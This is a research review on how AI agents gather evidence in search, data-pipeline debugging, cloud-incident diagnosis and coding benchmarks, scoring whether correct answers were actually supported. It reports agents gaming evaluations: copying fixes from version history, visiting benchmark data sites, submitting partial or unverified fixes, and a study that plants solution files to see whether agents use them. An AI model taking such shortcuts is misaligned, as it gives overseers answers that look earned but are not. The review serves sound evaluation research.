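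The researchers removed the snippet and kept the search method, ranking, instructions and headings the same. The agent ran on Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2025. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and BrowseComp-Plus has difficult questions about a collection of roughly 100,000 web pages.

| Question set | Accuracy with snippets | Accuracy without | Model calls per question with snippets | Model calls without |
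|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.3% | 42.4% | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| MuSiQue | 29.2% | 24.9% | 32.6 | 35.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 37.2% | 30.4% | 62.2 | 66.1 |

Without the snippets, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, and all three drops were statistically significant. The agent also made more calls. The scent model would predict this, since a heading gives a section's topic but may not show whether the section is relevant to the question.

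A snippet is a piece of the page, so it could also help by supplying a fact or a useful search term, even if the agent never opens the section. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of calls in this comparison, but not how often the agent chose the right section. Their experiment therefore shows that snippets help the agent answer, but only suggests that they do so by changing what it opens.

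In one of the runs, the correct answer was a mosque called Taj-ul-Masajid, and the search results included three of the four pages marked as evidence for it. The agent opened none of the three. Instead, it twice fetched sections from a page listing the world's largest mosques, which looked relevant to the question, and answered with the Faisal Mosque.

Agents had bigger problems than choosing badly among the results. On BrowseComp-Plus, no evidence page appeared in the results for 43% to 47% of questions, depending on the system. On the two Wikipedia sets, agents opened at least one evidence page and still gave an answer marked wrong on 48% to 60% of questions. Better cues can't help when the results contain no evidence page, and once an agent has opened one, they can help only if it still needs another.

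Giving an agent the full text of every search result also worked poorly in a test by Wang and colleagues. On BrowseComp-Plus, this agent answered 13.6% of questions correctly and used 142,000 tokens per question. An agent that used the same search method but chose which pages to open answered 34.7% correctly and used 68,000 tokens per question.

### Predictions that can be checked

If scent governs what agents open, they should leave sources with weak cues unopened and open them more often when the cues improve. A researcher could test this by changing an incident report's title from a ticket number to a phrase naming the affected table, while keeping the report's contents and position the same. The researcher should measure how often the agent opens the report, because the new title might improve the answer even if the agent never opens it. Mentioning a neglected source in the prompt also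 strengthens its cue.

Swapping the titles of a relevant and an irrelevant source would be a stricter test. An agent that follows scent should open the irrelevant source first, while one that opens files in a fixed order should behave as before. The theory also predicts that agents will miss a root cause more often when its name has little in common with the complaint's wording, even if it is no further away in the chain of tables.

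The patch model predicts that an agent will read more of each log when logs take more calls to reach. If the agent reads the same amount however many calls it takes, Charnov's rule doesn't describe its behavior, though it may still be good advice. For this test, the agent needs a budget that it knows about, because otherwise it would lose nothing by making extra calls.

According to the diet model, adding more raw traces to a workspace shouldn't make an agent more willing to open one, but removing most of the short reports should. If the agent still ignores the traces when it has almost nothing else to read, the reports aren't the reason.

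## How can a test tell a supported answer from a lucky one?

To check these predictions, researchers have to record what an agent opened as well as whether its answer was right. Most agent benchmarks report only pass or fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which success was misleading. Some coding agents found the finished fix in a project's version history, some web agents went to the site that hosts the benchmark's data, and other agents reproduced figures by reading text files instead of running the scripts.

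Checking whether a repair works isn't enough to tell a supported answer from a lucky one, because a repair can work without a correct diagnosis. Kwok and colleagues wrote simple patches that fill in blanks or delete duplicates without any diagnosis, and tried them on 53 DataTrace tasks. At least one patch restored the correct output in 51% of the tasks, but the patches identified the faulty object in only 6%.

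### Planting a fault and logging the search

A benchmark can grade an agent's evidence only if its designers know which evidence matters. Kwok and colleagues know this because they create the faults themselves.

The test starts with a working data pipeline, a chain of programs that turns source tables into reports. Software reads the database's catalog and code and builds a graph of how the parts connect. Each table, column, test, log or incident report is a node, and each link records a relationship, such as a view's dependence on a table.

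A generator then plants one fault from a library of 21 kinds. It might rename a column, duplicate a record that should be unique, or shift a date filter by a day. It runs the pipeline again and records what goes wrong. Because the generator records where it put the fault and where the symptom appeared, it can trace the path between them in the graph. This produces the reference evidence path without human labeling. The path can also include related evidence of other kinds.

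A task enters the benchmark only if the symptom is reproducible, the fault is solvable and the path is not trivial. In the main pool, 448 of 544 candidate tasks passed this check. Their paths had two to seven nodes, about five on average.

The agent receives the symptom, the names of the tables and tests, and a list of possible fault types. It can then inspect tables, sample rows, read documents, run queries and trace links until it submits a diagnosis. Software logs every tool call and the nodes it reached, so the evidence score doesn't depend on what the agent reports reading. The prompt also tells the agent to ground its diagnosis in artifacts "you actually inspected", so submitting an unsupported answer violates an instruction.

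### Scoring the evidence

Let V be the set of artifacts the agent opened and P the set of artifacts on the reference path. V ∩ P is the set of artifacts in both, and vertical bars around a set denote its number of members.

evidence recall = |V ∩ P| / |P|

evidence precision = |V ∩ P| / |V|

unsupported rate = correct answers with evidence recall below 0.5 / all correct answers

Recall is the share of the path that the agent opened, and precision is the share of what it opened that was on the path. In the exchange-rate example, the path consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables. The table below compares four hypothetical agents that all correctly name the exchange-rate table.

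| What the agent opened | Recall | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tables on the path | 3/3 | 3/3 | Supported |
| Revenue table, dashboard figure and build log | 1/3 | 1/3 | Unsupported |
| Payments and revenue tables | 2/3 | 2/2 | Supported |
| All 60 artifacts in a workspace | 3/3 | 3/60 | Supported |

Kwok and colleagues' guessing agent opens only the dashboard figure and the build log. They give it a recall of 1/3, but the formula gives 0 because neither artifact is on the path. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the agent's answer is unsupported with either value.

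The agent in the third row passes without opening the defective table, because the rule requires half of the path and that half need not include the root cause. The agent in the last row also passes, because it opened everything.

### What seven models did

The main test has 64 tasks, covering nine kinds of fault in 13 environments. Each model attempted every task twice, for 128 runs per model. The table shows the results for the seven models that Kwok and colleagues class as proprietary, all available by early July 2026.

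| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Mean evidence recall | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 0.82 | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 0.74 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 0.69 | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 0.80 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 0.84 | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 0.82 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 0.84 | 16.0% |

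On average, the models were right 48% of the time and had an unsupported rate of 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy and the lowest unsupported rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy, and Grok 4.5 had the highest unsupported rate.

The differences in the unsupported rate are too uncertain to rank the models. Of Grok's 39 correct answers, 9 were unsupported (95% confidence interval 0% to 44%), compared with 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 88 (0% to 26%). Kwok and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the 13 environments. The lower limit is zero for all seven models, which suggests that a few environments supplied most of the unsupported answers.

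More accurate models did not have clearly lower unsupported rates, and the same was true among the smaller models with downloadable weights. Qwen3.6-27B was right in 58.6% of runs, and 13.3% of its correct answers were unsupported. Qwen3.5-9B was right less than half as often, but only 5.7% of its correct answers were unsupported. Qwen3-8B had a rate of 62.5%, but it gave only eight correct answers, five of which were unsupported.

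Models with higher recall didn't always diagnose better. Gemini 3.5 Flash opened more of the reference path than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but its diagnosis was right less than a third as often.

These percentages describe the benchmark's mix of faults, which may differ from the mix in working systems. Nearly all the incidents that Kwok and colleagues collected from real users were silent errors in a query's logic, whereas most runs in the main test involved an explicit failure.

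### Answers that came from the error message

All 75 unsupported correct answers in the main test came from explicit failures.

| Symptom | Runs | Correct answers | Unsupported correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 602 | 326 | 75 |
| Silent drift | 294 | 105 | 0 |

The agents were right in 36% of runs when nothing reported the error, compared with 54% when something did. But whenever they were right about an unreported error, they had opened at least half of the path.

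In a pilot study, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed every fault caused by a renamed column while opening an average of only 37% of the path. Kwok and colleagues classed 92% of those runs as lucky guesses. GPT-5 probably needed so little evidence because an error message can reveal the answer. If someone renames a column, the next program that needs it fails with an error that names the missing column.

They tested this explanation with GPT-5-mini, a smaller 2025 model, by hiding the logs and replacing the exact symptom with a general description. The share of runs that ended in an unsupported correct answer fell from 15% to zero, mean recall rose from 0.81 to 0.90, and accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the drop from 15% to zero is a difference of three runs. In a separate test with GPT-5, hiding the logs but keeping the exact symptom barely changed accuracy (42% compared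 with 43%). The wording of the symptom therefore seems to matter more than access to the logs.

GPT-5 was making a reliable inference from the error message, which is a kind of evidence, so "lucky" is a poor description of an agent that is right every time. Simple scripts, such as one that always blames the object showing the symptom, found the faulty object in at most 11% of tasks. By the value-of-information formula, an agent that can already be nearly certain of the cause may gain nothing by opening another table.

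Kwok and colleagues object that an error shows where the pipeline broke, which may be several steps from the defect. An agent that hasn't looked further can't tell whether the usual explanation holds this time. DataTrace can plant false leads like those in the exchange-rate example, but none of the 896 runs in their main test included one. The shortcut therefore had little chance to fail, and the test doesn't show how often agents that stop at the error message would be wrong when it is misleading.

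### Allowing for other routes

Scoring against a reference path can also penalize an agent that finds the fault another way. Kwok and colleagues rebuilt the graphs for all 64 tasks and found several equally short routes to the cause in 22 of them. In seven tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route could open less than half of the reference path. Four of those seven have only one shortest route, but their reference paths combine the routes from several symptoms, so an agent could correctly trace one symptom to the cause and still count as having guessed. The analysis doesn't show how often this error occurred.

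*Cloud-OpsBench* reduces this problem by grading the facts an agent establishes instead of the route it takes. Its designers planted 754 faults of 57 types in two test applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. Both ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. After confirming that a fault had a visible effect, the designers saved the results of the diagnostic queries an agent might make. Agents query these saved results, so every agent investigates the same incident.

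In one case, payments are failing because a database has become read-only, and a user reports the failed payments. The agent has to find out which services the payment service depends on, choose the order service and request its logs, which show the rejected writes.

The reference for each case is a logical formula, such as one that requires fact A and either fact B alone or facts C and D together. Each case has a finite set of saved results, averaging 599 for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket system, so the designers could search for every result that reveals a given fact. An agent gets credit for finding the fact whichever tool it uses.

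Eleven models were right in 59% of the shop cases and 49% of the ticket cases on average. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without all the required evidence in 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all ticket cases. In some runs, agents named the right cause without tracing the failure to the affected service or making the checks that would confirm that cause.

These figures are shares of all cases, while DataTrace's unsupported rate is a share of correct answers. No model was right in more than 78% of the shop cases, so at least 42% of GPT-5's correct answers there lacked complete evidence. That is much higher than any of the seven main unsupported rates in DataTrace, but *Cloud-OpsBench* also has a stricter standard. It requires a complete chain from the symptom to the mechanism of the fault, while DataTrace requires half of a path.

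The designers want this chain to support reports and later repairs as well as the diagnosis, so an agent could have good grounds for its answer and still miss a required fact. People also have to decide which facts belong in the chain. DataTrace avoids that judgment by using the graph.

The model GLM-5.1 had similar accuracy when tested in several scaffolds, but how often it had complete evidence differed substantially. Scoring only the answers would have missed most of this difference.

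Other benchmarks for cloud systems also grade the path. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that labeling only the root cause reduces much of the task to pattern matching. Like Kwok and colleagues, Fang, Yang and colleagues use faults with known causes to reconstruct, step by step, how each fault led to its symptom. Kwok and colleagues report that Fang, Yang and colleagues found many correct answers lacked support. *Beyond Fault Localization* examined 5,000 runs and found that agents with the right answer often had an incomplete account of how the fault spread, and were especially likely to miss the links between affected services.

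*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes 400 cases in which an agent earns credit both for naming the faulty component and for covering the key evidence in each type of data. This scoring is meant to distinguish answers based on evidence from what the paper calls "keyword luck".

### Using successful runs as the reference

Many coding tasks come from real projects, so no generator planted the fault and recorded its path. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a reference from other agents' successful runs on the same task. It studies eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

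Sahoo and colleagues' software labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It merges successful runs into a branching map of routes that worked, leaving out the run it is about to score. It then scores that run from 0 to 100 on how well it matches the map and how orderly its steps are. They call a successful run that scores below 47 a "Lucky Pass".

By this measure, 122 of 1,136 successful runs (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% of its tasks, but 18.7% of its successful runs were lucky.

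| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Most of these runs are poor work, but they don't necessarily involve unread evidence, since an agent that tries one patch after another may have read every relevant file. Unverified runs are closer to the failure DataTrace measures, because the agent submitted a patch without checking a test result it could have produced.

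Sahoo and colleagues themselves classify the 15 valid but unusual runs as false alarms, so even a map built from several successful runs misses some good routes. Such a map can also miss a bad habit that the successful runs share. If most agents skip a log and still pass the tests, the log will not appear on the map, and skipping it will carry no penalty.

### Combining the answer and the evidence

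DataTrace reports accuracy and evidence separately. Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, combines them in a score for each attempt:

score = safety × (0.65 × correctness + 0.35 × process) × (1 − inefficiency)

The process score can include whether the agent used the required tools and gathered the required evidence. The order of these steps affects the score only when the task depends on it, such as when the agent must check something before it acts. Tasks with several valid routes can have their own scoring rules. In one scheduling task, the agent gets full marks for correctness if it finds any optimal schedule by searching, and its process score depends on the evidence it saw and what it wrote.

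The order of steps matters more for an agent that issues refunds than for one that only submits a diagnosis at the end. A refund agent that looks up the charge after paying would have perfect evidence recall, but its refund would still be unsupported. A test can catch this mistake by requiring the agent to gather evidence before it acts.

The combined score can't show whether a particular answer was supported. Suppose two agents are safe and efficient. The first is completely correct but earns nothing for process, so it scores 0.65. The second meets half of the correctness checks with a perfect process, so it scores 0.675. Their scores are almost the same, though the first may have guessed and the second investigated well but made mistakes. Xiao acknowledges that a combined score can hide such trade-offs and also reports the component scores separately.

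### Where the cutoff falls

An agent can raise its recall by opening more evidence, whether or not it knew what to look for. In a pilot that Kwok and colleagues ran with the GPT-5 family, agents with database tools but no way to trace links reached a recall of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for agents with mainly code tools, but their query cost was 3.5 times as high. Kwok and colleagues attribute the high recall to brute-force scanning.

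Precision helps to reveal scanning, but the unsupported rate doesn't include it. Low precision is also ambiguous. An agent that opens a misleading ticket and rules it out has done sensible work, but its precision falls because the ticket isn't on the reference path.

The cutoff of 0.5 is also a choice. Kwok and colleagues recalculated the unsupported rate with different cutoffs on a larger set of 20,026 runs, where unsupported answers were more common than in the main test.

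| Minimum recall for a supported answer | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.1% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 0.9 | 79.2% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 adds almost 29 percentage points, because many correct answers had a recall of 0.5 or slightly more. The same kinds of fault tended to have the highest rates at every cutoff, so comparisons between kinds of fault are more reliable than any single percentage.

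Human judgment could help set the cutoff. Kwok and colleagues designed a study in which three experts would read each trajectory and decide whether the evidence was sufficient, but so far they have tested the procedure only with simulated raters. They also used a language model to score whether agents justified their steps. A second model's scores were similar on average but often differed on individual runs, so the scores don't reliably show which answers were well supported.

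### Did the agent rely on what it opened?

Even with the right path and a sensible cutoff, recall measures only whether an agent opened the evidence. In a test with ten real incidents, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini opened every artifact on the reference path but still named the wrong object in 30% and 55% of runs, respectively. An agent that answers correctly may also have opened the evidence without using it.

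A more direct test is to hide the evidence and run the task again. Kwok and colleagues tried this on 55 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a tool call first reached an artifact on the path, their software replaced the result with a notice that access was restricted. The agent still got credit for opening the artifact and could continue investigating.

In the normal runs, the model gave 17 supported correct answers and three unsupported ones. When the software hid the evidence, the model named the same cause in 15 of the 17 supported cases and all three unsupported ones.

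The agent may never have relied on those artifacts, or it may have found the same information elsewhere, since the software didn't block every alternative source. Kwok and colleagues also didn't repeat the normal runs to see how often the answers change by chance. With so few cases, we can conclude very little from the difference between two out of 17 and none out of three.

A better experiment would repeat each normal run several times and hide the relevant facts from every tool that could reveal them. Kwok and colleagues also suggest replacing the real evidence with a decoy. In the exchange-rate example, a researcher could show the agent an exchange-rate table with correct dates and a payments table with an obvious error, without changing the complaint about the dashboard. An agent that relies on the tables should now blame the payments table. If it still blames the exchange rates, it is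 probably relying on the complaint or on its expectations about such faults.

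## Which sources do agents leave unopened?

Evidence recall measures how much of a reference path an agent opened, but not which kinds of source it missed. An agent that reads every table but never opens an incident report can have the same recall as one that skips sources at random. The difference matters because an agent will almost never see a fact recorded only in a kind of source it neglects.

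### Tables and code, but rarely incident reports

Kwok and colleagues recorded what agents opened in a synthetic data warehouse. Its incident tracker, where staff report problems, contained strong clues, such as a report of possible "duplicated payment rows or a bad join". GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each made 15 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which they used each kind of source.

| Kind of source | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
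|---|---|---|
| Links between tables | 93% | 100% |
| Data | 80% | 93% |
| Tests | 80% | 73% |
| Table structure | 67% | 93% |
| Code | 47% | 100% |
| Logs | 20% | 53% |
| Incident reports | 7% | 0% |

Only one of the 30 runs opened an incident report.

Agents might ignore reports that look thin or generic, so Kwok and colleagues built 43 more tasks from ten databases and filled them with realistic material. The reports described each problem as the affected staff saw it, and pointed to the area of the fault without naming its cause. The researchers ran each of three models 86 times.

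| Model | Opened the run log | Opened an incident report | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 3.5% | 43% |

The more capable models read the log far more often, but even GPT-5 opened a report in only 3 of its 86 runs. In a smaller test on three databases, the same models opened no reports in 54 runs. In these tests, GPT-5 failed to read that "the link to account is not populated", even though it had traced the links between tables, read four code files and profiled five tables.

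Kwok and colleagues found the same neglect in two published agents as well as in their own scaffold. SWE-agent, designed for coding, and Spider-Agent, designed for database work, both used GPT-4o-mini, and neither opened a report.

Agents opened reports when the report was the task. In the test with ten real incidents, only the user's complaint explained what the faulty query should have done, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 opened the complaint in all 60 runs. They could evidently use the tracker, but they didn't when it was one optional source among many.

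These incident-report figures all come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or other models from mid-2026 also tend to overlook such reports.

In DataTrace's main test, which used newer models, none of the seven proprietary models opened a query plan in more than 12% of its 128 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. Skipping the plan isn't necessarily a mistake, because a plan shows how a database will run a query, which is of little help in finding a missing value or a renamed column.

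Kwok and colleagues therefore looked at a fault that does show in the plan. They removed the join condition from a two-table query, so the database paired every row of one table with every row of the other. Agents still opened the plan in only about 4% of runs, but even here they may not have needed it, because they could locate the fault from a failing test.

### Taking the log away

Agents might ignore the incident reports in the tracker because the log offers the same information more conveniently. To test this, Kwok and colleagues removed the build and test logs and the changelog, a list of recent changes to the system. They left the tracker readable, kept the exact description of the failing test in the prompt, and repeated the ten-database test.

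| Model | Opened a report, log available | Opened a report, log removed | Correct, log available | Correct, log removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 2.3% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 3.5% | 5.9% | 43% | 42% |
| All three | 1.2% | 2.8% | | |

The overall rate rose from 1.2% to 2.8%, or from 3 runs in 258 to about 7 in 250. If the agents had been reading the log in place of the reports, removing the log should have sent many more of them to the tracker. Instead they relied on the tables, the code and the links between them.

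GPT-5 provides the best test of this explanation because it read the log in 70% of its normal runs, so removing the log took away a source it regularly used. GPT-4o-mini read the log in only 5% of runs, so removing it could hardly have changed that model's behavior.

The control rules out the log as the main reason for neglecting the reports, but the agents still had other substitutes. They had the exact symptom, which can reveal a lot about the fault, and they could query the data. The control also doesn't show that reading the reports would have improved their diagnoses.

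### Circling the same signals

Agents that diagnose cloud systems neglect different sources. *Beyond Fault Localization* examined faults in a train-ticket application made up of many services, small programs that call one another. Agents could query logs, metrics such as memory and processor use, and traces, which follow a request from service to service. The researchers had mapped how each fault spread through the services, so they could compare an agent's queries with the evidence it needed.

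Researchers tested nine agent frameworks on 500 faults with Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model from early 2026. They retested one framework, ThinkDepth.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. ThinkDepth.ai named the right service in 79.2% of cases with Qwen and 90.0% with Sonnet. Two researchers independently classified its 154 wrong diagnoses across both models, and their labels matched exactly for 144.

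The labels belong to three families. An omission means the agent could have retrieved the evidence but never queried it. A misreading means the agent retrieved the evidence but misunderstood it. A general reasoning failure doesn't depend on any single piece of evidence. One run can have several failures, so the counts below overlap.

| Family | Failure | Qwen (104 wrong diagnoses) | Sonnet (50 wrong diagnoses) |
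|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Did not examine the calls between the services it blamed | 71 | 27 |
| Omission | Did not check the resources or restarts of a named component | 66 | 17 |
| Omission | Did not compare with the healthy period before the incident | 54 | 13 |
| Omission | Did not check whether similar services had the same signal | 26 | 1 |
| Omission | Did not look closely enough to find the specific failing part | 17 | 9 |
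| Omission | Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 9 | 2 |
| Misreading | Confused the calling service's side with the called service's side | 64 | 43 |
| Misreading | Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 46 | 15 |
| Misreading | Took the loudest signal as the cause | 34 | 21 |
| General reasoning | Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 36 | 14 |
| General reasoning | Invented a cause outside the permitted list | 21 | 41 |
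| General reasoning | Gave up on a kind of evidence after an error or empty result | 13 | 0 |

Qwen made most types of omission more often than Sonnet, whose most common failure was a misreading. An agent can also omit evidence from a source it has opened, for example by querying the right table only for the hours after the incident. Resource data is the clearest example of an unopened source. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service at step 37 and stayed there until step 40 without inspecting its metrics. It then rechecked the symptom and blamed another service that the fault had affected.

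To see what the agents were doing instead, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 label 92,501 database queries by purpose. Human reviewers checked 1,000 of the labels and accepted 96%. With both Sonnet and Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai began by scanning for visible symptoms such as errors and delays. Sonnet then moved on to metrics and the connections between services, while Qwen kept returning to traces and logs. Qwen made five trace-following queries in a row 0.96 times per run, compared with at most 0.12 times for Sonnet.

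Qwen often listed the available metrics but rarely examined them. It queried the resources of a named component in 16.6% of runs, compared with 82.8% for Sonnet.

| Type of fault | Correct with Qwen | Correct with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Java runtime | 66% | 93% |
| Resources | 75% | 94% |
| Network | 82% | 89% |
| Web requests | 88% | 87% |

Sonnet's lead was largest on faults where the agent needs metrics, and it had no lead on faults in web requests. This suggests that Qwen lost accuracy by leaving the metrics unread. But Sonnet may also be better at interpreting metrics, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

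Agents that missed important evidence and gave a wrong diagnosis had usually made more queries than those that found the cause. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 50.7 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43.1 when it was right. With Sonnet, the averages were 38.2 and 30.5. Difficult faults probably account for some of the extra rounds.

Sometimes an agent tries a source but abandons it after an error or an empty result. This happened in 13 of Qwen's 104 wrong diagnoses (12.5%) and none of Sonnet's 50. The researchers also found it in 15.1% (about 103) of 684 runs on another application, which used six frameworks with either Qwen3.5-Plus or ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Those runs include correct diagnoses, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

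An empty result can mean that nothing is wrong, that the query was badly written, or that the faulty component has stopped sending data. An agent that drops the source doesn't find out which. *Beyond Fault Localization* gives an example from a third system, in which a disk fault on a storage machine appeared only as slow responses elsewhere. The agent, running on Doubao, blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never investigated the storage machines. The researchers found that the agent failed in several ways in this run, including by abandoning a source after a failed query.

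### How coding agents read

A code repository is usually too large for an agent to read in full, so the agent has to choose which files and passages to read. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied 384 runs in which an agent explored one of six real repositories. The agent had to explain something about the code, such as its overall structure or how a feature worked, without changing any files. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

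Two tools accounted for 80.1% of all calls. One returns an outline of a file or part of a file, and the other returns a chosen range of lines. The agents therefore worked mainly from outlines and excerpts. GPT-4o tended to read neighboring passages closely, while Qwen skimmed across files the most. DeepSeek typically used outlines to locate code, and GPT-4.1 had no dominant pattern.

Across all the runs, the agents left large areas of the repositories unvisited and concentrated on files central to the code's structure. They covered more of a repository when explaining its overall structure than when tracing one feature. Runs with the same model, task and repository could still take different routes through the files.

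An agent can accurately describe the passages it opened and still fail to answer the question, because it may not have opened the ones it needed. Language-model judges gave GPT-4o's conclusions 0.845 out of 1 for being grounded in what it had read, but only 0.174 for relevance to the task. Qwen's conclusions scored 0.868 for relevance.

Leaving files unread doesn't always make the answer worse. When Zhuo and Liu told the agents to work within 12 turns, all four models viewed fewer files and lines, but average relevance stayed between 0.608 and 0.632 across the four versions of the prompt. An agent can often learn a program's general structure from any of several sets of files. A diagnosis may depend on one particular record, so these results don't show that an agent tracing a fault can safely read less.

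Zhuo and Liu's agents could request outlines, line ranges and links between parts of the code, but they had no ordinary command line. The study therefore can't show how often coding agents read whole files, search for a word, or read only the first or last lines. Some single requests returned more than 1,000 lines, so excerpts were not always short.

Some scaffolds also offer packaged instructions, which an agent sees as a one-line description until it opens the full text. None of these studies measured how often agents open them. This is worth measuring because agents rarely asked for incident reports, which were also available on request.

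### Why agents leave sources unopened

An agent has less reason to investigate when the error message already suggests the answer. This explanation has the most direct experimental support. When Kwok and colleagues hid the logs and the exact symptom, GPT-5-mini opened more of the reference path.

But error text can't fully explain why agents leave incident reports unread. In the experiment with the unenforced rule on order numbers, a duplicate order inflated the totals, but no test failed and no program raised an error. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each made ten runs on each of three projects, and neither model opened a report or a query plan in any of the 60 runs. One of the projects had a report that described the inflated totals.

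In the same experiment, the agents stayed away from the reports but did use some sources less familiar than tables and code. GPT-4o-mini inspected the database's rules in all 30 of its runs, and GPT-5-mini did so in 21 of 30.

Agents may leave incident reports unopened because they see few cues pointing to them. From DataTrace's standard prompt, an agent learns the names of the tables and tests and that it can trace links between tables, but the prompt doesn't mention the incident tracker. The agent has tools for listing and reading reports, but the prompt includes no titles that might suggest a report is relevant. Agents traced links in nearly every warehouse run and opened a report in only one, as information foraging theory would predict.

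Experiments give this explanation some support, since GPT-5-mini never opened reports under the original prompt but opened them in every run when a revised prompt advertised the tracker. But advertising a source is close to telling the agent to use it. Kwok and colleagues did not isolate the effect of cues, which would require changing the reports' titles while keeping the instructions the same. Cues also affect models differently. Qwen and Sonnet could list the same metrics, but Sonnet was much more likely to follow up.

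The agent's framework also seems to matter. *Beyond Fault Localization* compared how often each type of failure occurred in wrong diagnoses across six frameworks and two models. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical proportions, the same framework with different models averaged 0.950, while different frameworks averaged 0.767. The failures include misreadings and reasoning failures as well as omissions, so these figures don't show how much the framework affects which sources an agent opens.

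Agents may also choose tools out of habit. Jia and Li (2026) found in *AutoTool* that an agent's next tool is often predictable from its last few calls, a pattern they call "tool usage inertia". They analyzed 6,014 tool calls from 322 runs in ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory. In 88.7% of cases, the agent's next action after moving to a new place was to look around.

They measured predictability using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

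| What is known about the agent's recent calls | Uncertainty about the next tool | Equivalent number of equally likely tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50 bits | 11.3 |
| The last call | 2.52 bits | 5.7 |
| The last two calls | 1.93 bits | 3.8 |

Predictable behavior can be sensible, such as looking around after entering a room. Jia and Li used this predictability to save money. Their software made some of the predictable calls without consulting the model, up to 30% of all calls and never two in a row. On ScienceWorld, this reduced the average number of model calls per task from 23.3 to 17.8, while the average share of sub-goals completed fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.708. The agent in that test ran on Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025.

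Jia and Li didn't test whether inertia makes agents overlook evidence, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A direct test would give agents the same task, evidence and prompt, but vary the tools they had just used. If inertia matters, agents that had been reading tables should be less likely to open a relevant incident report than agents that had been reading other reports.

Another possible reason for the uneven use of sources is that models rarely encountered some kinds during training. Kwok and colleagues suggest this, but they didn't measure what the training data contained. It is more plausible for query plans than for incident reports, since public code-hosting sites contain many bug reports. Any lack of exposure also didn't prevent the models from using the tracker, because they opened it whenever the report was the task.

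Zhuo and Liu offer indirect evidence that prior knowledge affects where agents look. Language-model judges scored whether each move was based on evidence from the run or on what the model already expected. Requests for a file outline averaged 0.464 out of 1 for reliance on evidence, and following links in the code averaged 0.827. The agents may have chosen which files to outline partly from general knowledge of how software projects are organized, or from familiarity with well-known repositories such as Flask. Telling the agents to treat that familiarity as only a weak guide barely changed how many files they opened.

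## Do agents use the evidence they have already seen?

An agent can find the evidence it needs and still not use it. Engländer and colleagues tested for this in April 2026 by placing a task's complete solution where an agent was likely to find it and recording whether the agent used it.

### Planting the solution

The researchers adapted SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, and two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and AppWorld. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a computer's command line on tasks such as processing data or administering a system. In AppWorld, it uses simulated apps for everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars.

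On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the researchers saved the solution as a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, they added a command, described in the help text, that prints the solution.

The discovery rate is the share of runs in which the planted solution appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. The interaction rate is the share of all runs in which the agent ran a command that named the solution, for example to read or execute the file.

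Each model attempted each task ten times, so the researchers could also estimate how likely an agent is to interact with the solution at least once in k attempts:

interaction@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number in which the agent interacted with the solution, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent interacts in 3 of 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 0.30 and interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. The same formula gives discovery@k if c counts discoveries.

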